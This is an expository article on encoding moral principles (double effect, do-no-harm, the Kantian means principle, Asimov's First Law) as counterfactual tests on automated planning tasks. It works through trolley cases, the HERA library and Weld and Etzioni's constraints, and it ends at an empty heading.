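# Testing action plans against double effect, do-no-harm and the Kantian means principle

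## The moral principles and the question they raise for planners

An automated planner is a computer program that takes a description of a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal. It searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a situation in which the goal holds. Research on planners has mostly aimed to find some plan that works, or the best one by a given measure, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel observe in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. But a plan that works can still hurt someone. Moral philosophers have long asked when a person may do good when it involves harm, and several of their answers depend on whether the act caused the harm and whether the harm helped to produce the good. A program could in principle test a plan for these causal links before anyone carries it out.

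### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers usually trace the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who discussed killing in self-defence in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*. He argued that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". In his view, someone who kills an attacker while intending only to save his own life does not act unlawfully, unless he uses more violence than the defence needs.

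The doctrine took its modern form later. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, mentions a dispute over whether it really goes back to Aquinas or to a manual of moral theology by Jean-Pierre Gury. A much-cited statement is that of Joseph Mangan, from 1949, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A person who foresees that an act will have a good and a bad effect may perform it if four conditions hold together:

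1. The act, taken by itself, is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough to match it.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* has a slightly different list. It includes a duty to avoid the bad effect if the good can be achieved without it, and it specifies that what matters is the causal order of the effects, which need not match their order in time. This distinction is important for anyone who wants to automate the test, because a harm can occur before the good without contributing to it.

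A common illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and may excuse the tactical bomber, because only the terror bomber needs the deaths. They do not always excuse the tactical bomber, since a harm does not become acceptable merely because nobody intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but that benefit does not come close to justifying the death.

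Two ambiguities in the double-effect tradition become pressing when a machine has to return a verdict. Markoč points out that, depending on the reading, meeting the four conditions is either only sufficient for an act to be permissible or also necessary, so that an act that fails any of them is wrong. He thinks most defenders hold the stronger reading, and a program that must sort every plan into permissible or impermissible needs it too. The second ambiguity is how strictly to treat harm as a means. In traditional Catholic use, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. A secular version can be milder, requiring a weightier justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect, with no fixed line between the two.

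### The switch and the footbridge

The cases philosophers now use to test the doctrine began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can only steer from a track where five men are working to one where a single man is working. The judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds a culprit for a crime, and he can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, one person dies if the five are saved. Foot wrote that most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

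Double effect offers an explanation for the difference between the driver and the judge, which Foot illustrated by asking what each would do if things went slightly differently. If the man on the track finds a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver does not jump down and kill him with a crowbar, because he never needed the man to die. The judge does need the innocent man to die, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge has to make sure he dies some other way.

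The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver and the judge with two cases that are more alike. According to Lillehammer in *The Trolley Problem*, the footbridge case appeared in a 1976 paper and the bystander at the switch in a 1985 paper.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person who also cannot escape.

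In the footbridge case, the same trolley is heading for the same five people, but there is no side track. The bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. If she pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley and save the five, but he will die.

Both choices result in one death instead of five. Yet Markoč reports that most people think the bystander may throw the switch but must not push the man. Lillehammer stresses that either case alone is just a tragic choice, and that the philosophical problem is to explain why people judge the two differently when the harms are equal.

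Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, considered a simple account of the difference, on which an agent uses a person to save others only if the rescue would have failed without him. She tried it out on the switch case and on a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. If the one person had vanished just before the agent began, the bystander at the switch could still have saved the five, but the surgeon could not have, and neither could the bystander on the bridge.

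Thomson did not think the proposal solved the problem. She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, with a man on it heavy enough to stop the trolley. Here the bystander needs the man, because without his body the trolley would come round and hit the five from the other side. Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn the trolley, because a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. Her own explanation appealed to rights. The bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat, and turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge infringes his.

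Foot doubted the doctrine for a different reason. She described a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, though the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. His death is of no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, and five lives outweigh one. The plan therefore seems to satisfy the doctrine, but Foot and Thomson both thought it plainly wrong. Foot concluded that the distinction between injuring people and failing to help them matters most, and that intention is secondary. The switch case is also unsettled, since by 2008 Thomson had come to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley.

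Both philosophers who made these cases famous rejected double effect as the explanation of them. Their objections leave the distinction between means and side effect intact, and a program may well be able to draw it. But they show that a program could draw it correctly and still reach a verdict that thoughtful people won't accept.

### Three principles to keep apart

Discussions of the trolley cases often run together three prohibitions that come apart under pressure.

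The do-no-harm principle is the broadest. It forbids an agent from causing harm for any purpose. Acting in either the switch or the footbridge case violates it, because a person dies who would have lived had the bystander done nothing. Doing nothing always satisfies the principle, even when five people die, because the bystander has not caused their deaths.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle is narrower. An agent may cause harm as a side effect, but not as a means to a goal. The principle therefore permits throwing the switch but not pushing the man. It is one part of double effect, which adds requirements about the act itself, the agent's intentions and the balance of good and bad.

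The Kantian means principle is about how persons are treated, and only indirectly about harm. It comes from the Humanity Formula, one of several formulas Immanuel Kant gave for his supreme moral law, which forbids treating people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares a taxi driver with a horse. A passenger may use either to get across town, but the driver has chosen this work for ends of his own, and the passenger must treat him in a way to which he could consent, for instance by paying the agreed fare.

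A small change to the footbridge case shows why the Kantian means principle needs its own test. Suppose that the trolley has an automatic brake that stops it as soon as a person lands on the track, and that the heavy man climbs back up unhurt. Nobody has been harmed, so the push violates neither of the two harm principles. But the bystander has still thrown a man off a bridge, without asking him, because his body was useful. Thomson insisted that shoving a person infringes one of his rights even if it does him no harm, and a Kantian would reach a similar verdict for a different reason.

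### Why single actions are the wrong thing to judge

All of these principles were developed around single acts, such as pulling a switch or pushing a man, but a planner combines many actions. For example, a household robot whose goal is a working lamp in the hall might have a plan with three actions. It switches off the electricity at the fuse box, replaces the broken light fitting, which it can do only while the power is off, and switches the electricity back on.

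Judged alone, the first action looks bad because it leaves the house dark and lets the freezer warm up. A rule against any step that makes things worse would forbid it, but no other plan leads to a working lamp. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about utilitarian reasoning, which ranks choices by the total good in their results. An agent that applied it to each step separately could never accept a temporary loss for a much larger gain later, even if the plan as a whole were the best available.

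It is just as easy to mistake a harmful action for a harmless one. Suppose the robot switches off the power, and a resident notices and takes the chance to tighten a loose wire in the oven. When the robot switches the power back on, the resident gets a severe shock. A general description of the action "switch on the electricity" doesn't mark it as dangerous. It became dangerous because of what the resident did in between, and the robot's earlier action contributed to this, since the resident would have left the oven alone with the power on. The harm can only be found by looking at the whole sequence in its setting. Thomson warned against regarding a human act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure". This should be less tempting with a plan, because its internal structure is already written down.

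### Causal models and counterfactual questions

To say what caused the shock, or what it was useful for, we need to know which events depended on which others, and a record of events doesn't show that. A film of the afternoon would show only the power going off, the resident opening the oven, the power returning and the injury.

A causal model supplies that. It consists of variables, such as whether the power is on, whether the fitting is sound and whether the resident is touching a wire, and rules for how each depends on the others. The lamp lights if the fitting is sound and the power is on. The resident opens the oven if the power is off. He gets a shock if the power returns while his hand is on the wire.

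We can use such rules to answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. We change that one thing, keep the rules the same and work out the consequences again. A planner already has most of the information needed, because its list of actions specifies when each action is possible and what effects it has. The model must also include changes that happen without any action by the agent, such as the trolley continuing to roll.

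Lindner and colleagues build their tests on two counterfactual questions. The first is what would have happened if the agent had followed the plan but left out a certain action. If the robot never restores the power, the resident gets no shock, so restoring the power is a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have occurred without it. Restoring the power is also needed to light the lamp, but under the do-no-harm principle this benefit does not excuse the injury.

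The other question is whether the plan still reaches its goal when the action stays in and one of its effects is deleted. If the robot restores the power and the shock is deleted, the lamp still lights, so the shock was a side effect. If the bystander on the footbridge pushes the man but the fact that he ends up dead on the track is deleted, nothing stops the trolley and the five die. The goal fails, so the deleted fact was a means. Thomson's thought experiment is similar, but it removes the whole person from the world rather than a single fact about him. No deletion rule settles by itself the old dispute about intention over how finely to divide such facts, and whether the bystander needs the man's death or only his weight on the rails.

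Many programs choose actions without using moral principles like these. Their designers assign a number to each possible outcome, high for survival and low for death, and the program picks the plan with the best total. A heavy penalty for injuries, for example, would lead the household robot to check the oven before restoring the power. But if the score counts only survivors and deaths, throwing the switch and pushing the man off the footbridge score the same, so a program that maximises the score will push the man in one case just as it throws the switch in the other. The designer can add a separate penalty for pushing people off bridges, but only if she anticipates the case.

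The counterfactual tests can require a lot of computation for longer plans. There are seven ways to leave out one or more actions from a plan of three, and more than a billion for a plan of thirty. What does causal structure add to a score based on outcomes, and how much computation does using it require?

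## Describing a planning task so that its plans can be judged

To find out what would have happened without an action, we need a description of the world that we can run again with that action left out. Lindner and colleagues write this description as a planning task in an extended version of SAS+, a standard notation in planning research. They add conditional effects, events that happen by themselves, and a moral value for each action and fact.

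### The parts of a planning task

A planning task ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩ consists of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. For example, a task in which a household robot has to repair the lamp in the hall can be described with three variables. The power is on or off, the light fitting is broken or sound, and the resident is away from the oven, touching the loose wire or injured. A fact pairs a variable with one of its values, as in "power = off". A state gives every variable exactly one value, so this example has twelve possible states.

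In the initial state the power is on, the fitting is broken and the resident is away from the oven. A goal usually fixes the values of only some variables. Here the goal is "power = on" and "fitting = sound". Since it specifies nothing about the resident, a sequence of actions that achieves the goal counts as a plan even if it injures him.

An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can carry out the action, and effects. Replacing the fitting has the precondition "power = off" and the effect "fitting := sound", where ":=" assigns a value to a variable. Some effects are conditional. For example, switching on the power always restores the current, but it injures the resident only if he is touching the wire. Every task also includes an empty action, with no precondition and no effects, which lets the agent wait.

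Exogenous events have the same form as actions, but the agent does not choose them. Each happens automatically at listed times if its precondition holds. In the robot's case, the resident reaching into the oven is an event at time 1 with the precondition "power = off", so his reaction is part of the modelled environment.

Time passes in steps. In each step the agent acts first, and then any events due at that moment take place:

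sᵢ₊₁ = Δ(sᵢ[aᵢ])

Here sᵢ[aᵢ] is the state that results from performing action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and Δ applies the events. In the robot's plan, the resident touches the wire in the first step, just after the power goes off. The third step restores the power, which achieves the goal and injures him. If a plan ends before the last event is due, Lindner and colleagues extend it with empty actions. Otherwise the plan of the bystander at the switch would end when she pulled the lever, before the trolley reached anyone.

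Finally, a function u assigns a moral utility to every fact and to every action the agent can choose, but not to exogenous events. A negative utility means bad, zero means neutral and a positive utility means good. The sign is enough to mark something as harmful, but comparing one death with five also requires the size of the numbers.

### The switch and the footbridge as planning tasks

Lindner and colleagues describe the switch case with four variables: the one man, the five men, the tram and the lever. The five men are on the right-hand track.

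- Initial state: man = alive, men = alive, tram = start, lever = right.
- Goal: men = alive.
- Action "pull": no precondition. If the lever is at the right it moves to the left, and if it is at the left it moves to the right.
- Event "advance", at times 1 and 2: a tram at the start moves onto the track that the lever selects. A tram on the right track kills the five men, and a tram on the left track kills the one man.
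- Moral utility: +5 for men = alive, −5 for men = dead, +1 for man = alive and −1 for man = dead. Pulling the lever has utility 0, as do all facts about the tram and the lever.

If the bystander pulls the lever at once, the states follow one another like this:

| Moment | Lever | Tram | One man | Five men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | right | start | alive | alive |
| After "pull" | left | start | alive | alive |
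| Time 1, after "advance" | left | left track | alive | alive |
| Time 2, after "advance" | left | left track | dead | alive |

The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If she does nothing, the tram is on the right track at time 1 and has killed the five men at time 2, so the final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If she waits one step before pulling, the tram has already taken the right track and the lever makes no difference. Doing nothing does not meet the definition of a plan for this goal, since the five men die. Lindner and colleagues judge it anyway, because the moral question is whether she should act or stay passive.

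The footbridge task has only two variables. The man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five men are either alive or dead.

- Initial state: man = on bridge, men = alive.
- Goal: men = alive.
- Action "push": precondition man = on bridge, effect man := dead on track.
- Event "advance", at time 1: if man = on bridge, then men := dead.
- Moral utility: +5 for men = alive, −5 for men = dead, +1 for man = on bridge, −1 for man = dead on track and −1 for the action of pushing.

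After the push, the man is dead on the track. When the tram advances at time 1, the condition for killing the five no longer holds, so the five survive and the final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Without the push, the man is still on the bridge at time 1, the five die, and the final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

The two tasks therefore have the same totals, 4 for acting and −4 for doing nothing. The value of the action itself differs, at 0 for pulling and −1 for pushing, but it does not enter the total because an action is not a fact in the final state. The event also differs, because what happens to the five men depends on the state of the one man in the footbridge task but not in the switch task. This difference in the event is why the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the push but permits the pull.

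The footbridge encoding takes two shortcuts. It treats the man's death and his position on the track as one fact, although whether to separate them is part of the dispute about what the bystander intends. It also makes the five die if the man is on the bridge, rather than if no body is blocking the track. These conditions are equivalent as long as the man can only be on the bridge or dead on the track. But if a modeller added a third value for the man having gone home, the five would survive even though nothing blocked the tram. The moral tests would not expose this mistake, because they don't check whether the description of the world is correct.

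### The skipping rule

Suppose we want to know whether switching off the power contributed to the resident's injury. We swap that action for the empty action and run the rest of the plan. But the robot can replace the fitting only while the power is off. Under the ordinary rules, a sequence containing an impossible action cannot run, so the question would have no answer.

Lindner and colleagues therefore use a different rule for counterfactual questions, under which the agent skips any action whose precondition fails and continues with the next one. The robot skips the replacement, and switching on the power changes nothing because the power is already on. The fitting is still broken, but the resident never touches the wire and nobody is hurt, so the injury would not have happened if the robot had left the power on.

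The same rule applies when we delete an effect and keep the action. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and then Alice. It can serve only people who want tea. Lindner and colleagues point out that if we delete Bob's wish from the effects of the announcement, the robot can't serve Bob, but Alice still gets her tea. Without the skipping rule, the whole plan would fail when the robot tried to serve Bob, and we could not tell that Alice's tea never depended on his wish.

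Removing an action from a plan may also change the effects of the actions that are still possible. If a bystander pulls the lever twice, the second pull returns it to the right. Without the first pull, the second would move it to the left.

The rule as Lindner and colleagues state it has a flaw. Their formula leaves the state unchanged whenever the agent skips an action, which, taken literally, also stops everything else in the world for that step. Suppose the bystander must unlock the lever before she can pull it, and the tram advances at times 2 and 3. If we leave out the unlocking, she has to skip the pull. If the world stops during that step, the tram misses its first advance. At time 3 it only reaches the right-hand track, and no later event takes it to the five men. The formula therefore has the absurd implication that they survive because she did not unlock the lever.

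*Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, avoids this by replacing a skipped action with the empty action. The agent does nothing for one step, but the tram keeps moving and the five men die at time 3. This is surely the better reading, since exogenous events are by definition not up to the agent.

Even on this reading, the rule has the agent follow the remaining steps without reconsidering them. A real robot that found Bob did not want tea might offer him coffee. So the answer describes what the rest of the plan would have done, which can differ from what the agent would have done.

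### Two choices about moral value

Lindner and colleagues assign values to actions and to their effects separately. An action can be neutral even if all its effects are bad, or bad even if it harms nobody. They do this because deontology, as they define it, judges an act by what kind of act it is, whatever its results. A modeller who wants the two sets of values to agree has to choose them accordingly.

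This gives the modeller a lot of influence over the verdict. Lindner and Möllney note in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that many textbooks say deontology forbids pulling the lever in the trolley problem, whereas their model permits it because pulling has the value zero. They say a modeller can get the textbook verdict by giving the pull a negative value, and they think this is justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the man's death are the same act. So a program reports that the footbridge plan contains a bad action because someone judged pushing to be bad and gave "push" the value −1.

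The zero point also matters, because the double-effect principle in the form used by Lindner and colleagues requires a plan to have a positive total value. The trolley tasks give positive numbers for survival as well as negative ones for death. If we counted only deaths, pulling the lever would be worth −1 and doing nothing −5. Pulling would still rank higher, but its total would no longer be positive, so it would fail the principle.

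Their second choice is to score only the final state, by adding up the utilities of all the facts that hold in it. Suppose the household robot treats the injured resident after restoring the power, and he recovers fully. The final state then has a working lamp and a healthy resident, as if the accident had never happened. Benninger likewise observes that the do-no-harm principle does not forbid avoidable harm if a later action undoes it.

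Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to record temporary harms by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and then stays true. For the robot, we could add a variable "resident was injured", which starts at "no" and has a utility of −1 for "yes". Whenever switching on the power injures the resident, it also sets this variable to "yes", and no action can set it back. The variable is still "yes" after he recovers, so a test of the final state alone will detect the injury. Lindner and colleagues note that one of two rules Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994 forbids causing a harm even if the agent heals it later, and a variable like this lets the planning task reproduce that stricter behaviour.

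A marker with only the values "yes" and "no" does not record how many times the resident was injured or how long he took to recover. If he never recovers, the final state contains both the injury and the marker, so the total includes the same harm twice unless the modeller gives one of them a utility of zero.

### Causal agency models for a single decision

The planning task grew out of a simpler format. In 2017, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, presented HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots that judge actions by several ethical principles. One reason for using several was that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* lists Python and Prolog versions of the library and has students write their models in YAML, a plain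 text format for structured data. Its tutorials cover single decisions and planning tasks.

A causal agency model describes one decision in six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W). All its variables are either true or false. For the switch case the parts are:

- A, the actions: a₁ is throwing the switch and a₂ is refraining.
- C, the consequences: c₁ is the death of the one person and c₂ is the death of the five.
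- F, the structural equations, which say what causes what: c₁ := a₁ and c₂ := not a₁.
- I, the intentions that go with each action: by throwing the switch, the bystander intends to throw it and intends that the five do not die.
- u, the utilities: −1 if the one dies and +1 if not, −5 if the five die and +5 if not.
- W, the options: each makes exactly one action true.

Choosing a₁ makes c₁ true and c₂ false, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4, and choosing a₂ gives −4. These totals match those in the planning task.

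Refraining has its own variable, a₂, but no equation contains it. The equation for c₂ mentions only a₁, and the five die if the bystander doesn't throw the switch. In the model, therefore, refraining never causes anything. Lindner and Möllney explain that this is how the format separates causing harm from letting it happen. Someone who thinks that standing by can cause a death would reject the model before applying any principle to it.

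Consequences can depend on other consequences. In one of the HERA examples, a robot caring for the elderly Mr Smith tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it can't motivate him to exercise. The lie causes a false belief, the belief motivates him, the motivation gets him to exercise and the exercise makes him healthy. The program works out the result by starting with the consequences that depend only on the action and moving down the chain. This works only if the chain never loops back, so two variables can't depend on each other, even indirectly. The modeller must again decide where to put the moral values. In this example, the −1 can go on the false belief or on the act of lying.

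Counterfactual questions are easier to answer in this format. The program overrides the equation of one variable, such as the false belief. It needs no rule for skipping actions, because there are no later actions whose preconditions could fail.

Lindner and colleagues also made a version for a robot that is uncertain about the utilities. It assigns a probability to each of several causal agency models. In their example, the robot is uncertain whether baking people a cake is good and whether killing three of them is good. Four models cover the combinations of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and each starts at 0.25. The robot observes someone praising a cake, and then someone condemning a death. It assumes that each observation has a probability of 0.8 if it fits the true values and 0.2 if it doesn't. The probability that cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.40 after the first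 observation and 0.64 after the second. This reduces the need to set every number by hand, but engineers still have to write the causal equations and the intentions themselves. The format also can't represent individual persons, so the Kantian means principle needs an extended version.

A causal agency model is enough when an agent makes one choice from a short list and the consequences follow without further action. The model has no preconditions and no time, and each variable has only one value for each option. The household robot needs the power off and later on again, which a single variable cannot represent. A modeller could create a separate variable for the power at each moment, but that means writing out by hand what a planning task generates from a few action descriptions. Treating the whole repair as a single action would avoid that work, but then we couldn't remove just the switching-off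 to test whether it led to the injury.

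## Testing whether a plan causes harm

Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan must not end in a harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of its actions. Lindner and colleagues define the principle so that a program can check it by replaying the plan with some actions removed.

### The do-no-harm test

The check has four steps:

1. Run the plan and list every fact in the final state that has a negative utility.
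2. Choose a set of actions in the plan and replace each of them with the empty action.
3. Replay the altered plan from the initial state under the skipping rule, and see whether any harm on the list is missing from the new final state.
4. Do this for every possible set of actions. If a listed harm is ever missing, the plan is impermissible. Otherwise it is permissible.

Let s(π) be the final state of a plan π. The plan is permissible if every fact f in s(π) with u(f) < 0 is also in s(π′), for every plan π′ that we can make by replacing actions of π with empty ones.

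Pulling the lever in the switch case fails this test. The final state contains one harm, the death of the one man. Without the pull, which is the plan's only action, the tram takes the right-hand track and the man lives, so the plan is impermissible. The five men die in the replay, but this does not change the result, because the list contains only harms from the original run.

If the bystander does nothing, the list contains the death of the five. Her plan already consists of empty actions, so replacing them with empty actions changes nothing. The five die in every replay, and the plan passes. The agent is therefore permitted to do nothing in any planning task, although this may not achieve its goal.

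The household robot's plan for the lamp also fails, because the resident would stay unhurt if the robot skipped either switching the power off or switching it back on. In this case, the robot has a harmless alternative. The resident can reach into the oven only at time 1, so the robot can wait one step before switching off the power and still repair the lamp.

### Why the test removes combinations of actions

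Removing one action at a time misses any harm that two actions are each enough to cause, although it would be simpler. Suppose a cooking robot puts peanut oil in both the soup and the sauce, and a guest with a severe allergy eats both. If we remove the oil from only one dish, the other still makes him ill, so neither action is a but-for cause of his illness. He stays well only if we remove the oil from both.

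We could also remove all the actions at once, which compares the plan with doing nothing. This would detect the harm from the peanut oil but miss other cases. Suppose a resident is trapped in the cellar. A robot unlocks the cellar door, fetches a tool and locks the door again with the resident still inside. He is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, but he would be free if the robot had left out only the last step.

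Lindner and colleagues discuss a plan in which one action removes a harm and a later one brings it back. They want the principle to reject this plan because the later action causes the harm anew. Their definition therefore covers every combination of actions, even though the number of combinations doubles with each action added to the plan.

### The Asimovian principle

The do-no-harm principle always permits an agent to do nothing. The First Law that Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his science fiction is stricter. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.

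Lindner and colleagues turn this into the Asimovian principle. A plan π is permissible if every harm in s(π) is also in s(π′) for every sequence of actions π′ the agent could carry out. This differs from the do-no-harm principle only in the range of alternatives, which now includes actions outside the plan.

In the switch case, neither option satisfies this principle. If the bystander pulls the lever, one man dies who would otherwise have lived, and if she does nothing, five people die whom she could have saved.

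When Lindner and colleagues write of an "alternative plan" in the definition, they must also be counting action sequences that miss the goal. A programmer could overlook this, because a plan normally has to reach the goal. If only alternatives that reach the goal counted, pulling the lever would pass, because the bystander cannot save the five without killing the one. But Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither option is permissible. Their procedure for checking the principle confirms the broader reading, since it drops the original goal and uses a planner to search for any way to avoid the harm.

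The principle also applies to each harm separately. Suppose a lifeguard robot can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. Whichever swimmer it rescues, the other drowns, and the robot could have prevented that death by rescuing the other swimmer instead. The Asimovian principle therefore forbids rescuing either swimmer and also forbids doing nothing. An agent in this position needs another principle to decide what to do.

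Every plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies the do-no-harm principle. If the plan's final state contains no harm, it satisfies both. If the final state contains a harm, no sequence of actions could have avoided it, because the plan satisfies the Asimovian principle. The shortened plans in the do-no-harm test are sequences of actions, so none of them avoids the harm either. The converse is false, since doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle but violates the Asimovian principle whenever the agent could have prevented a harm.

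The proof assumes that an agent who skips an action does nothing for one step, as in Benninger's version of the skipping rule. If the whole world stopped for that step, as it does in the printed formula, a replay might avoid a harm that no real sequence of actions could avoid.

### Weld and Etzioni's earlier rules

Asimov's law had inspired planning researchers 25 years earlier. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint to prevent such accidents:

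- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C holds in the initial state, it must still hold after every action.
- **restore(C)**: if C holds in the initial state, it must hold again in the final state, unless the goal requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal. If the software agent can free disk space only by deleting files that have no backup, it must refuse the order. The goal takes priority over a restore constraint, so the agent may leave a file uncompressed if it cannot otherwise do what the user asked.

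Weld and Etzioni's planner enforces these constraints while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it checks whether any of the action's effects would violate a dont-disturb constraint. If so, it can look for a way around the problem, such as backing up a file before deleting it, or else reject the action. For restore constraints, the planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. Weld and Etzioni admit that this can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may have chosen an action whose mess can't be cleaned up when another action would have made none.

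These constraints can be stricter or looser than the do-no-harm principle. If the agent causes a harm and later heals it, the plan violates dont-disturb but not the do-no-harm principle. The robot that locks the resident back in the cellar violates the do-no-harm principle but neither constraint, since he was already trapped at the start. Weld and Etzioni also describe dont-disturb informally as a rule that no action may make C false. That version would forbid locking the door again, but their formal definition applies only to conditions that were true at the start.

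Both constraints compare later states with the initial one, so neither requires asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This works only if the agent is the sole source of change, as Weld and Etzioni assume. In the switch case, a bystander who does nothing would violate a dont-disturb constraint on the lives of the five, simply because they were alive at the start and dead at the end.

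Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, use a similar case to criticise comparing the first state with the last. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the tram turns, this comparison would lead to wrongly blaming the person at the lever for the death. The do-no-harm test avoids this because the victim also dies when the plan is replayed without the lever being pulled.

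### A poisoning that passes the test

The reasoning that clears the person at the lever can also clear a murderer. Suppose an agent poisons a man one step before a rockfall would have killed him. We can describe this with a single variable:

- Initial state: man = alive.
- Action "poison": precondition man = alive, effect man := dead.
- Event "rockfall", at time 2: man := dead.
- Moral utility: −1 for man = dead.

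| Moment | With the poison | Without the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | alive | alive |
| Time 1 | dead | alive |
| Time 2, after "rockfall" | dead | dead |

The final state contains the harm "man = dead" with or without the poisoning, so the plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. It even satisfies the Asimovian principle, because no action available to the agent would have saved the man. If the agent could warn him in time, the Asimovian principle would forbid the poisoning, but the do-no-harm principle would still permit it because the warning is not part of the plan.

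Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination, when something else would have been enough to cause the harm without the act. Sarmiento and colleagues distinguish two forms, following the legal scholar Richard Wright: pre-emption, in which one cause takes effect before the other can, as the poison does here, and duplication, in which both take effect together.

Two factories that discharge waste into a lake can illustrate both pre-emption and duplication. Either discharge alone is enough to make the water too dirty for the treatment plant, which leaves a village without drinking water. If one factory starts production a few hours before the other, its discharge pre-empts the other's. If both start at once, the discharges duplicate each other. In both cases the village would still have lost its water if only one of the factories had operated, so but-for reasoning implies that neither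 factory caused the harm.

The do-no-harm test would reject the polluter's plan if a single agent ran both factories, because we could remove both actions from the plan. It rejects the plan of the robot with the peanut oil for the same reason. But we can't remove another agent's discharge or the rockfall, because they aren't part of the plan. Testing combinations of actions therefore detects overdetermined harm only when all of its sufficient causes are in the plan.

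The poison shortened the man's life by one step, so the test is wrong to pass the plan even though he was going to die anyway. The final state does not show when he died. We could try replacing "man = dead" with "died at time 1" and "died at time 2", each with a utility of −1. Removing the poison would then remove "died at time 1", and the plan would fail the test, as it should.

Unfortunately, the same change makes the test reject treatment that prolongs a life. Suppose a patient would die at time 1 without treatment and dies at time 2 with it. The final state after treatment contains the harm "died at time 2", which would not be there without the treatment. We could instead give a negative value only to dying too early, but then the modeller would have to know in advance when each person would otherwise have died, which is the sort of question the test was meant to answer.

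### Interventions in a causal model

If the but-for definition of cause is the problem, another definition might work better. Lindner and colleagues also use a but-for definition in the HERA library, which judges single decisions. There, a fact y is a cause of φ if both are true and φ becomes false when we force y to be false.

The result depends on what happens to the other variables when we intervene. As printed, the definition gives every variable outside the intervention the truth value it had in the original model. Taken literally, this means nothing ever causes anything else. In the example of the robot that lies to Mr Smith, we could set the variable for his false belief to false, and he would still be motivated, exercise and become healthy. Lindner and colleagues clearly intend something else, since they treat the belief as a cause of his health. An implementation has to override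 the chosen variable's equation and then recompute everything downstream.

Even with this correction, the poison is not a cause of the man's death. HERA's published examples include a case with the same structure. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person into the sea, where he will die. If we set the throwing to false and recompute, the boat sinks and he drowns with the others. His death is therefore not a consequence of throwing him overboard under HERA's definition. Lindner and colleagues mention definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that go beyond but-for causes, but they consider these unnecessary for their purposes.

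As Sarmiento and colleagues describe the approach Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, we may hold certain other events fixed while we remove the suspected cause. If the harm then disappears, it counts as a cause. In the poisoning case, we first need a separate variable for whether the rockfall kills the man. It actually doesn't, because he is already dead. If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the poison, he survives, so the poison counts as a cause of his death.

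This is the verdict we wanted, but we reached it by imagining that a rockfall hits a living man and leaves him alive, which the model's own rules exclude. Halpern has conceded that such a step is "violating the way the world works", when discussing a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Sarmiento and colleagues object that a finding of cause should rest on facts about what happened. They add that different versions of the definition let us hold different things fixed, and they compare choosing between them to a policy decision.

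It is hard to accept the first objection without also giving up the test for means, because that test also imagines impossible situations. It keeps an action and deletes one of its effects, and a push that leaves the man on the bridge is as impossible as a rockfall that spares its victim. The disagreement about what we may hold fixed is a more serious problem for a programmer, who has to choose one rule.

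### Tracing the causal chain

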